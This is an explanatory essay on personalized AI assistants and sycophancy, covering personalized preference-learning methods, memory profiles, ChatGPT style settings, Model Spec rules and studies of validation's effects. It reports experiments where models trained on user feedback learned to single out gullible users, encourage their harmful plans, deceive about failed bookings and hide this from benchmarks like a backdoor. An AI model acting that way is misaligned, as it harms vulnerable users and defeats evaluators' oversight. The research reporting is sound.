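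Gârbacea therefore expects personalization to help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. LaMP doesn't test how much an assistant should disagree with its user. Whether personalized pushback leaves anyone worse off also depends on what counts as a loss, since a borrower who likes affirmation gets the reply they prefer but may still end up $50,000 in debt.

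One objection is that pooled training already satisfies hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have nothing to compare their assistant with. This answer is fair for tastes in length or formality but less reassuring for flattery, since participants in the three-assistant experiment could compare assistants and a small majority still chose validation.

Another objection is that a detailed profile helps a system manipulate its user. Gârbacea replies that forcing the majority's taste on everyone is also a form of manipulation. But only a personalized assistant can look for the flattery that works best on a particular person.

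A user's tastes also have to be stable enough for the model to learn. Gârbacea expects preferences about communication style to be fairly stable, but tolerance for risk to change with the situation. A taste for pushback could be stable or could change with the situation too.

### Three ways to learn a personal taste

One approach sorts users into groups with similar tastes. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, modify a common training algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The ordinary version writes several replies to a prompt, scores them, and calculates for each one

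(score − average score) / spread of the scores

Training makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The average and the spread come from the replies to that one prompt, but Wang and colleagues take them from all earlier replies to users in the same preference group.

Suppose borrowers who want criticism are hard to please, and replies to them have averaged 0.3 with a spread of 0.1. The assistant writes three replies to one of these borrowers, which score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The ordinary algorithm compares each reply with the average of the three, so training doesn't make the middle one more or less likely. The modified algorithm compares it with the 0.3 average for such borrowers, and because it scores a full spread higher, training makes it more likely. This is meant to stop users who are easy to please from dominating what the model learns.

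The researchers, who work at Apple, tested the method mainly on movies. Given a person's history and four candidates, a model trained this way picked the next movie correctly 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained with the ordinary algorithm. The other tests involved music and book reviews and descriptions of songs. None of the tests covered users' taste for pushback. To use the method for that, a company would still need a way to group users by how much pushback they like.

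Another approach infers a person's taste from a few of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a model several of a new person's choices and have it predict the next one, without retraining. They prove that a simplified version of such a model will get some new people's preferences wrong if its only data is which options they chose, even with unlimited examples. Other statistical methods can recover a person's tastes from enough varied choices, so this limit comes partly from the simplified model. But a few choices reveal little about how strongly someone feels.

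Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. In the psychological model they use,

strength of preference = ½ × (average choice / average time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one reply and −1 for the other. A rater in the loan example with a utility difference of 1 has an average choice of 0.46 and takes 0.23 units of time. A rater with a difference of 4 has an average choice of 0.96 and takes 0.12. If the difference rose to 40, the choices would hardly change, but the time would fall to about 0.01. Response times could therefore identify people with very strong preferences when their labels can't.

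Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on 42 people's choices between foods. They held some people out of training and gave the model 16 choices by those people. It then predicted 63.1% of their other choices without response times and 70.5% with them. Applying this to chatbots would be harder. People have to read two replies before they choose, so a slow choice might mean only that one reply was long.

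The third approach doesn't require knowing who gave which label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) represents each option as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option from the preferred one. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The method treats each direction and its opposite as possible tastes. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the method gives the most weight to the directions that best predict that user's answers.

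Anonymous labels may not show how many raters strongly want a correction. Fitting the model to each user avoids this weakness because it requires only a direction that separates corrections from affirmations, and then the new user's own answers.

Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot control, with tastes that included driving fast, keeping to the right lane and avoiding collisions. They built on work by Luo and colleagues, who had tried the idea on language models but tested only how well it predicted people's choices, not how a trained assistant behaved. Even if the method worked for chatbots, the directions would be unlabeled, so one that seemed to measure pushback might also measure length or warmth.

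### When training finds the people who like validation

An assistant can learn to treat users differently even without a separate reward for each user. Training on ordinary thumbs-up clicks is enough, as long as the conversation gives some clue about the kind of person who is clicking. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this.

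They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to do it. Each conversation included background about the user, which made those in the minority seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent.

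Even when only 2% of users belonged to the minority, the model learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report the same result when the minority differed from other users in background details other than gullibility.

If 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and two prefer encouragement, a model that can't tell them apart gets 98 thumbs-ups by giving everyone sound advice, while one that can gets all 100 by encouraging the other two. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying even a tiny minority, because treating those users differently doesn't lose any thumbs-ups from the majority.

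Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users judge replies to their own messages, those messages can contain clues about which tricks will work on them. Author-coupled labeling carries this risk in addition to the shared mistakes discussed earlier.

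Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the model scored about the same as the original. The benchmarks don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior, and an average over all users would hide it anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the behavior to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

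Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the total. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in a setting where a booking tool failed, the filter changed the form of the deception. Instead of learning to claim that it had made the booking, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip.

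Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and decided what the simulated users would reward. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group of users, but it doesn't measure how often training on real users' clicks would lead to this. They didn't run the experiment on real users, partly for ethical reasons.

The closest later test, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), had more complicated results. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to have supportive conversations with simulated users, using the user's emotional reaction at the end as the reward. In the standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from zero to 50% and kept everything else the same.

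They then tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The community had blamed the writer in half of them. A reply counted as an endorsement if it cleared the writer without naming any fault. The original model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left that rate almost unchanged. The rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training.

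The models had lowered their standard for endorsing anyone, rather than learning to single out the people who wanted validation. Endorsements of writers who were at fault rose nearly as much when the writers asked the model to be honest about it (11 points) as when they made no request (13 points). The models also endorsed more of the writers who were not at fault, and they could still distinguish those writers from the ones at fault about as well as before.

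In this experiment, the push toward flattery came from users who wanted validation, since it disappeared when there were no such users. Pooling then passed that push on to everyone else, including people who asked for the opposite.

The model had little chance to target individual users, because a user's first message gave a weak clue to what they wanted. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to target users, as in the 2024 experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It became 5 to 33 points stricter with at-fault users who had other goals.

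Hiding users' tastes therefore led the model to flatter everyone somewhat more, while revealing them led it to flatter the people who wanted it almost all the time. Neither version made the model better at endorsing only those who deserved it. The main experiments used one small model and simulated users, and real people may react differently. But when at-fault writers asked for honesty, five of six other published models trained for empathy also endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did.

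### What profiles and memory add

Many assistants personalize their answers without further training by storing facts about a user, or a summary of past conversations, and placing this text before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how this affects inappropriate agreement in 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama.

They wrote 3,298 test messages, each designed to draw agreement from a model talking to a particular fictional person. Each model answered the same messages with different text placed before them, either a profile or a conversation. A profile was one paragraph describing the person the message was designed for or someone else. A conversation was 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long, about the length of a short book. It contained either talk by a fictional person or questions about science, math and coding, or a mixture of both.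 The table shows the change relative to having no added text.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the same person's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then science questions | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
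| Science questions only | −1.45 |

Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so a matching profile increased the rate by about a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. The average increase was about 7 points for both high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, so the effect was no smaller when an error would do the user more harm.

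In the controls, somebody else's profile made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile can't explain the increase in agreement. The length of the text can't explain it either, since the science questions slightly reduced agreement. The user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, perhaps because the models gave less weight to distant text. A conversation with the same person may also have made the profile redundant.

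The people were fictional, and each message was written to push a model toward agreeing with that person. The 7 points therefore measure how sensitive the models are to a profile under difficult conditions, not how often real users get bad advice.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 38 American college students, who took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks and asked an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

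Each model answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile that an AI had condensed from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated increases in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Added by conversations | Added by memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
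| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No reliable change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

For three of the models, a short profile raised sycophancy much more than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and that instruction, rather than the profile itself, may have made the models more agreeable. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy in three models, by 5 to 15 points, whereas unrelated science questions lowered it slightly in the Meta experiment. The two studies used different models and different texts, and it isn't clear which explains the contrast.

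Jain and colleagues also had two of the models describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. The models did not flatter the students they described more accurately any more than the others. In political explanations, however, the replies came closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views correctly.

The test messages in the Meta experiment varied in how open the fictional user seemed to disagreement. Without added text, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open. Those signals were in the messages themselves, so the results don't show that a profile lets a model identify users who like validation. Jain and colleagues did not compare students who wanted to be challenged with students who didn't, so their results can't show it either. A student who likes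 hard questions would also have had a memory profile, and might have received the same softer advice because of it.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that look up stored facts about a user and add them to the prompt. The benchmark has 1,700 questions about 20 users. All four systems lowered the scores of every model tested, by 26.2% to 61.1%. Those totals are a weak measure of flattery, since more than half of the questions check for repetitive answers and another quarter check whether the model brings up irrelevant personal details.

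The questions about sycophancy are more useful here. Some contain a factual error connected to the user's interests, and others invite the model to take the user's side in a moral dispute. A score of 100 means the model fully resisted. On the factual errors, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The results for moral disputes were similar.

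Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant to the question. The models they examined gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention per word as the question. This may explain why the replies shifted toward the user's views, although attention measurements alone can't prove it.

The researchers tried several ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model saw them. The methods that reduced these problems most, by up to 20%, also made the model worse at recalling facts about the user when it needed them. Methods that preserved its recall reduced the problems by at most 6.7%. A question about the loan may match both a useful memory, such as the borrower's income, and a harmful one, such as the borrower's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency.

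### Which tastes a model should learn

Most advocates of personalization accept that it needs limits. Williams and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues that describes both benefits, such as greater user satisfaction, and risks, such as echo chambers. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts an assistant's behavior into three categories. The assistant can freely adapt its style, tone, length and format. It can adapt how it handles emotionally charged subjects and questions of value if there are safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has inferred. It must keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone.

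Pushback involves all three. The model can correct the borrower tactfully or bluntly, which is a matter of tone. It is a matter of fact whether the loan falls due even if the coins lose their value, and a question of values how hard to press an adult who understands the risk.

Gârbacea's principle is that an assistant may adapt behavior that mainly affects the user, but must not adapt behavior that affects others. That doesn't settle the loan case, because the borrower would bear most of the loss. The stronger reason to keep the facts the same for every user is that people who prefer validation are rarely asking for false information. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judged flattering and non-flattering assistants equally objective. An assistant that learns from users' choices can't distinguish those who knowingly gave up the warning from those who never noticed it was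 missing.

A developer could respect this distinction by giving each reply a score with two parts:

total score = shared score for substance + personal score for delivery

Some methods split the reward into a part shared by all users and a part specific to each user. But everyday feedback mixes the two, so a thumbs-down on a blunt correction may lower that user's personal score for all corrections.

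One solution would be to learn the personal part only by comparing replies with the same content. The borrower could choose between the tactful and the blunt correction, but neither choice would teach the assistant to drop the warning. The same approach could cover the warning's length, whether it comes before or after the encouragement, and whether it is phrased as a question. Nobody seems to have tested this for pushback. It would also require a person or model to judge reliably whether two replies have the same content, which is hard because softening a criticism can remove it.

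Existing memory systems need a different safeguard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for correction, but the system would first have to recognize such questions. Jain and colleagues propose comparing the personalized reply with one written without any context. If the reply without context warned about the payments and the personalized one didn't, the assistant could restore the warning and keep the friendlier wording. This would catch flattery that the profile added but miss any that was also in the reply without context. In the student experiment, the models cleared the user 30% to 73% of the time with no context.

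Users may also object to having their need for reassurance recorded. In *PRISM-X*, 530 participants rated kinds of personal data that an assistant might use, and they rated psychological data 12 to 16 points lower than chat history on all three measures. A profile that labels someone as dependent on approval is psychological data, even if the system inferred it from their chats.

A strict limit on what models may learn also has a drawback. Some people find unrequested warnings presumptuous, and an assistant that ignores this will annoy them every time. Gârbacea also worries about the opposite error, that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well removes the friction that might lead them to change. Both concerns are reasons to be cautious about inferring a taste for validation from past behavior. For example, someone who accepted comfort after a breakup hasn't agreed to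 be spared bad news about a loan a year later.

An explicit request is better evidence of what a user wants. A borrower who writes that they understand the risk and only want to compare interest rates has shown that they know what they are declining, so the assistant can leave out the lecture without calling the plan a good one. But models don't reliably separate withholding criticism from giving approval. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model that was shown users' goals, it told nearly everyone who wanted reassurance that they were not in the wrong, including the people who were.

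## Letting users choose how agreeable the model is

A company can let the would-be borrower choose whether to be challenged, instead of guessing their preference from past chats. That setting stays in effect until the borrower changes it. OpenAI promised more choice of this kind when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, and users can now adjust how warmly or bluntly ChatGPT writes. It is harder to establish whether those settings also change how often ChatGPT corrects people.

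### What ChatGPT users can set

After the complaints about flattery, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o later in 2025. Many users found the new model less conversational and less friendly, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI responded by letting people choose between models and promising to make GPT-5 warmer. In November it added three styles, Professional, Candid and Quirky. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which users can set to more, less or default.

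By mid-2026, OpenAI listed a default style and six alternatives for ChatGPT. It had previously also listed Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. A user's choice applies to all their chats, including existing ones. It doesn't necessarily apply to emails or code that the user asks ChatGPT to write, and saved memories or instructions in a conversation can override it.

OpenAI describes the setting as a matter of tone that "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". Its sample replies mostly fit that description. When a user asks whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT expresses doubt in every style. The replies differ more when a user says that someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered, and asks whether they are overthinking it. In the Friendly, Professional and Candid styles, ChatGPT tells the user that they probably are. In the default style it calls the reaction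 "totally normal", and in the Efficient style it tells them, "You are assuming intent from silence." OpenAI picked these short samples, so they can't show how the styles differ on average.

The description of the Candid style goes beyond tone. OpenAI recommends it for checking plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way" and promises clear warnings about risks and gaps. In the loan case, the missing repayments are such a risk. If ChatGPT mentions them in the Candid style but omits them in another, the setting has changed the substance of the advice. It may well mention them in the Friendly style too, since OpenAI promises trade-offs and likely outcomes there. Users can openly choose more criticism, but OpenAI doesn't describe any style as more agreeable, so the closest option for users who want more validation is a warmer style.

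Assistants other than ChatGPT also offer such options. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that some AI labs have begun to let users choose among several personalities. In the same article, Raphaël Raux, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complains that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

### What the companies' rules allow

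OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it and how. The table shows how the October 2025 version treated agreeableness.

| Rule | Level | What a user needs to do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a suitable tone and style | Guideline | Hint at a preference, or state one |
| Point out when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | Hint at a preference, or state one |
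| Don't flatter users or agree with them all the time | User | Give an explicit instruction |
| Don't lie, including by withholding important information | User | Give an explicit instruction |

Above these are safety rules that users can't change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company protects truthfulness and objectivity more than tone so that people can rely on them and they don't "quietly drift based on vibes".

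The loan warning's protection depends on what the borrower asks. An assistant breaks both user-level rules if it is asked for an opinion of the plan, praises it, and leaves out the repayments. If the borrower asks only for interest rates, the warning looks more like a note about long-term goals, and the assistant might drop it after a few signs of impatience. The rule against withholding important information could still apply, so the assistant has to judge how much the borrower already understands. Once the borrower understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

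Users can get more bluntness or more agreement by asking for it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to be roasted, and says the model should generally go along with it despite a rule against abuse. In another example, a frustrated user no longer wants to hear both sides, and the assistant offers to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI treats hints differently from explicit requests. Someone who writes curtly may get curt replies, but someone who seems to be hoping for praise should not get praise they haven't earned. OpenAI also commits, in products such as ChatGPT, to never letting customization or personalization override a rule above the guideline level. A menu option that suppressed corrections would seem to break that commitment, even though a user could ask for much the same thing in a message. It is less clear how the commitment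 applies to custom instructions, which are both customization and an explicit request.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules and kept most other rules as defaults that users can change. The model still should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) ("OpenAI's Model Spec now governs remembering"), from the German trade site KIberblick, style should follow users' preferences more closely than before, but the model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference.

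Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. The new version warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that decides for itself what a person really wants. The model should mention consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little in difficult cases. The borrower who has heard the warning once and sounds annoyed is a difficult case. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

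Anthropic's default is close to the tactful correction. Amanda Askell, a lead author of its constitution, said in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that a model may tell people something hard to hear, but shouldn't be "harsh and mean" about it. Asking the assistant to drop the warning is a larger change to that default than asking for a harsher reply, because it affects the assistant's honesty and not just its tone.

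### The case for choice

Some people find unrequested warnings presumptuous, and an adult who knows the risks of a loan can reasonably ask not to hear about them every time. A setting is a more open way to meet that request than a memory system, because users know what they chose and can reverse it. They may never find out that a memory system has inferred from their chats that they need reassurance.

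Choice also helps people whom a single default doesn't suit. Whether it reduces flattery depends on what that default was. In the three-assistant experiment, 54.6% of people chose the validating assistant. Suppose everyone were offered the same menu and chose in the same proportions. The share of people with a validating assistant would fall from 100% to 54.6% if the old default validated everybody, but rise from zero if it was neutral. Real assistants are closer to the first case, since they affirm users considerably more than other people do. A menu could therefore reduce flattery overall even if most people picked the flattering option.

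Ibrahim and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude from their experiment that a choice of assistants "does not reduce preferences for sycophancy", but every participant had a choice, so there was no comparison group without one. Their broader conclusion, that a menu is unlikely to be enough alone, is easier to accept, because more than half of the participants still chose validation. A menu also doesn't help people who never open the settings, because they get the default, which still depends on pooled training.

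A third argument is that validation may do some people good. Raux studies this question at MIT with Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral. According to LaMontagne, they separate two things that "sycophancy" usually covers. "Verbal" sycophancy is flattery, reassurance and a pleasant tone, while "numerical" sycophancy means moving an answer away from the facts and toward what the user believes. This is close to the distinction between tone and substance.

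The researchers plan to measure both kinds of sycophancy in leading models, then have people use AI tools with different levels of it, record how far their opinions shift, and check whether they make better decisions. They also ask how confident people are at the start and whether they notice the sycophancy. The group had not reported results when LaMontagne described the project. They reason that a beginner who distrusts accurate advice might follow it if the assistant were more encouraging, while someone who already believes everything an assistant tells them might need less encouragement. This reasoning is more persuasive for reassurance than for altered answers, because a nervous employee gains from trusting a correct figure, but it is hard to see how trusting a wrong one would help them.

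A finished experiment gives this view some indirect support. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each completed ten decision tasks from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. Some had no chat, some talked to an ordinary AI model, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model's framing favored whatever the participant was already inclined to do, yet talking to it made people's choices less polarized on average. Perhaps the information in its replies outweighed the framing.

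That result shows that flattering language doesn't always distort what people do. Validation may still do harm, because an average can fall even if the chat pushed some participants further in the direction they already favored. The paper also raises the objection that its tasks aren't the decisions people worry about, since a standard choice problem has none of the emotion of a quarrel with a partner.

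### What three weeks of validation did

The main evidence against offering validation comes from the four experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues ran before they let people choose. In the first, people said they look to those close to them more than to AI for emotional support and recognition of their strengths. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a validating or a neutral assistant. They rated the validating one higher on both of the things people said they want from those close to them, by 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for recognition, but did not find it reliably more informative.

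In the third experiment, 592 people had a similar conversation and then predicted how raising the same matter with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had talked to the validating assistant expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26). These effects are small and concern imagined conversations.

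For the fourth experiment, which lasted three weeks, the researchers recruited 1,364 participants to match the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each participant to a validating, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The topics all involved questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm. The table compares the validating assistant with the neutral one.

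| Outcome | Validating compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| How much more people felt understood by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No reliable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No reliable difference |
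| Intellectual humility | No reliable difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No reliable difference |

By the end, people with the validating assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. But they didn't withdraw from other people. They felt better after their conversations than people with the other two assistants, though the three groups did not differ in emotional well-being. Of the four main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, only the preference about advisers differed. The researchers had also planned the satisfaction measure, but as an exploratory one.

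The drop in satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the validating assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That hardly matters for one user, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it could matter across hundreds of millions, especially if the effect grows over months, though it might instead level off. Because the comparison is with a neutral assistant, we can't tell from it alone whether validation lowered people's satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

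This experiment assigned assistants to participants at random, which makes its causal claim credible. But people who choose a validating style may react differently from people who are assigned one, and this is the bigger limitation when applying the result to a menu of styles.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) as evidence that a single conversation with sycophantic AI can make people's political views more extreme. Their own three-week experiment, which concerned personal problems, produced weaker results on certainty. People with the validating assistant felt surer of their views than people with the challenging one, but not reliably surer than people with the neutral one. If both results hold, a validating style might do more harm in an argument about immigration than in one about a flatmate.

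### Whether warmth can leave the substance alone

A natural compromise is to let users choose the tone while the company keeps the substance fixed. OpenAI's levels of authority and Gârbacea's proposed "bounded personalization" both roughly follow this plan. The borrower could then choose how much encouragement came with the warning, but would always get the warning. This works only if a warmer assistant corrects people as often as a cooler one.

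A developer who tries to change only a model's tone can also change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who also worked on the three-week experiment, found both effects named in the title of their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. One possible explanation is that warm people tend not to contradict each other in the human writing models learn from, so a model that imitates their warmth also picks up their reluctance to disagree.

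Instead of training a separate model for each style, a company could instruct a single model to be warmer. But instructions about style can also change the substance of the answers. Naveed and Fain told a "soft-sycophantic" assistant to disagree very gently, and it gave fewer correct answers under pressure than the default assistant did. They also told it to acknowledge the user's view first, which is partly a matter of substance, so gentleness may not explain the whole drop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues told AI judges to reward courtesy or supportiveness, and this had a similar but small effect on the model those judges trained.

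Tone and substance may still be separable. The *Nature* title includes the word "can," and a developer who knows about the problem can test for it. One test would give every style the same set of sound and bad plans and count how often each style warned the user. If the default warned about 90% of the bad plans and the warmest style about 85%, the warmest style would give 50 fewer warnings per 1,000 bad plans. The test would include sound plans because a blunt style could fail by criticizing people who were right.

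The test would have to be large, because a gap of 5 percentage points between styles could easily be due to chance with 20 bad plans per style but would be clear with 1,000. OpenAI's published test scenarios for the Model Spec cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples, so they might miss a difference of this size.

The results should also be broken down by topic. Anthropic, in a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, reports sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A warm style that did no harm in tax questions might do considerable harm in the conversations where people are most likely to want warmth. ChatGPT's setting applies to both kinds of conversation, so someone who turns up the warmth after a breakup will still have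 it on when they ask about the loan.

### Who chooses validation, and whether companies follow them

Letting users choose how agreeable a model is may harm some of them, even if the options are well tested. People who choose validation may be the ones who most need pushback, and companies competing for users may give them more and more validation. Evidence supports some parts of this argument, but others are conjecture.

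There is good evidence that many people choose validation, at least for personal advice, but not that these people are wrong more often than others. Whether they are matters a lot, because the same menu of styles can falsely reassure very different numbers of people. Suppose 55 of 100 borrowers pick a style that endorses every plan, the other 45 pick one that questions bad plans, and 30 of the 100 plans are bad. If people's choice of style is unrelated to the quality of their plans, 16 or 17 borrowers will hear that a bad plan is good. If 24 of the 30 people with bad plans choose validation, 24 will hear it. If people with bad plans tend to be worried and look for criticism, so that only nine choose validation, nine will hear it.

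Either pattern is plausible. Someone who suspects that a plan is weak may avoid criticism or may seek a second opinion. Across their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of validation were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. This counts against the idea that only an easily identified, vulnerable group is at risk. But the researchers did not measure how often people were wrong, and their participants had not chosen validation.

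A modified version of the three-assistant experiment could directly test whether people at fault in a conflict choose the validating assistant more often. Participants would bring real conflicts, and independent judges would decide who was at fault.

People might also become less likely to switch back. In the three-week experiment, participants felt more understood by the validating assistant as time went on, which gives them little reason to change the setting. But some heavy users say they grew tired of a chatbot's praise and reduced it. No experiment has followed people for months while leaving them free to change their setting.

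The training behind these style settings could make flattery worse. A setting clearly shows what a user wants to hear, which allows a model to flatter selectively, as it did when Zhang and colleagues revealed simulated users' goals during training. If a company trained its warm style on thumbs-up clicks from the people who had selected it, those clicks could push the style from warmth toward agreement. This is a prediction based on a small model and simulated users, not a description of what any company does. A company could avoid the risk by leaving those clicks out of the style's training, or by using them only to choose between replies with the same content.

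The evidence that competition pushes companies to make assistants more agreeable is limited and mixed. OpenAI responded to complaints that GPT-5 was cold by making ChatGPT's warmth adjustable, and participants in several experiments said they were more willing to return to an assistant that affirmed them. But one company's response to one set of complaints doesn't show that companies are competing this way. Flattery also doesn't always appeal to users. Naveed and Fain found no sign that people preferred openly sycophantic assistants to an ordinary one, and the public reaction to the GPT-4o update was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it. Axios suggests that Claude's popularity may reflect growing demand for stronger guardrails, although people choose an assistant for many other reasons.

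Offering a choice of personalities could reduce the pressure to flatter users as well as add to it. A company with only one personality risks losing either the people who want comfort or the people who want criticism, and more people may want comfort. A company with several can keep both groups without making its default more flattering, though it could still compete with other companies to offer the most agreeable warm style. OpenAI has committed to optimizing replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders can't see the training, but after each update they could send the same bad plans to every style and publish how many warnings each one gave.
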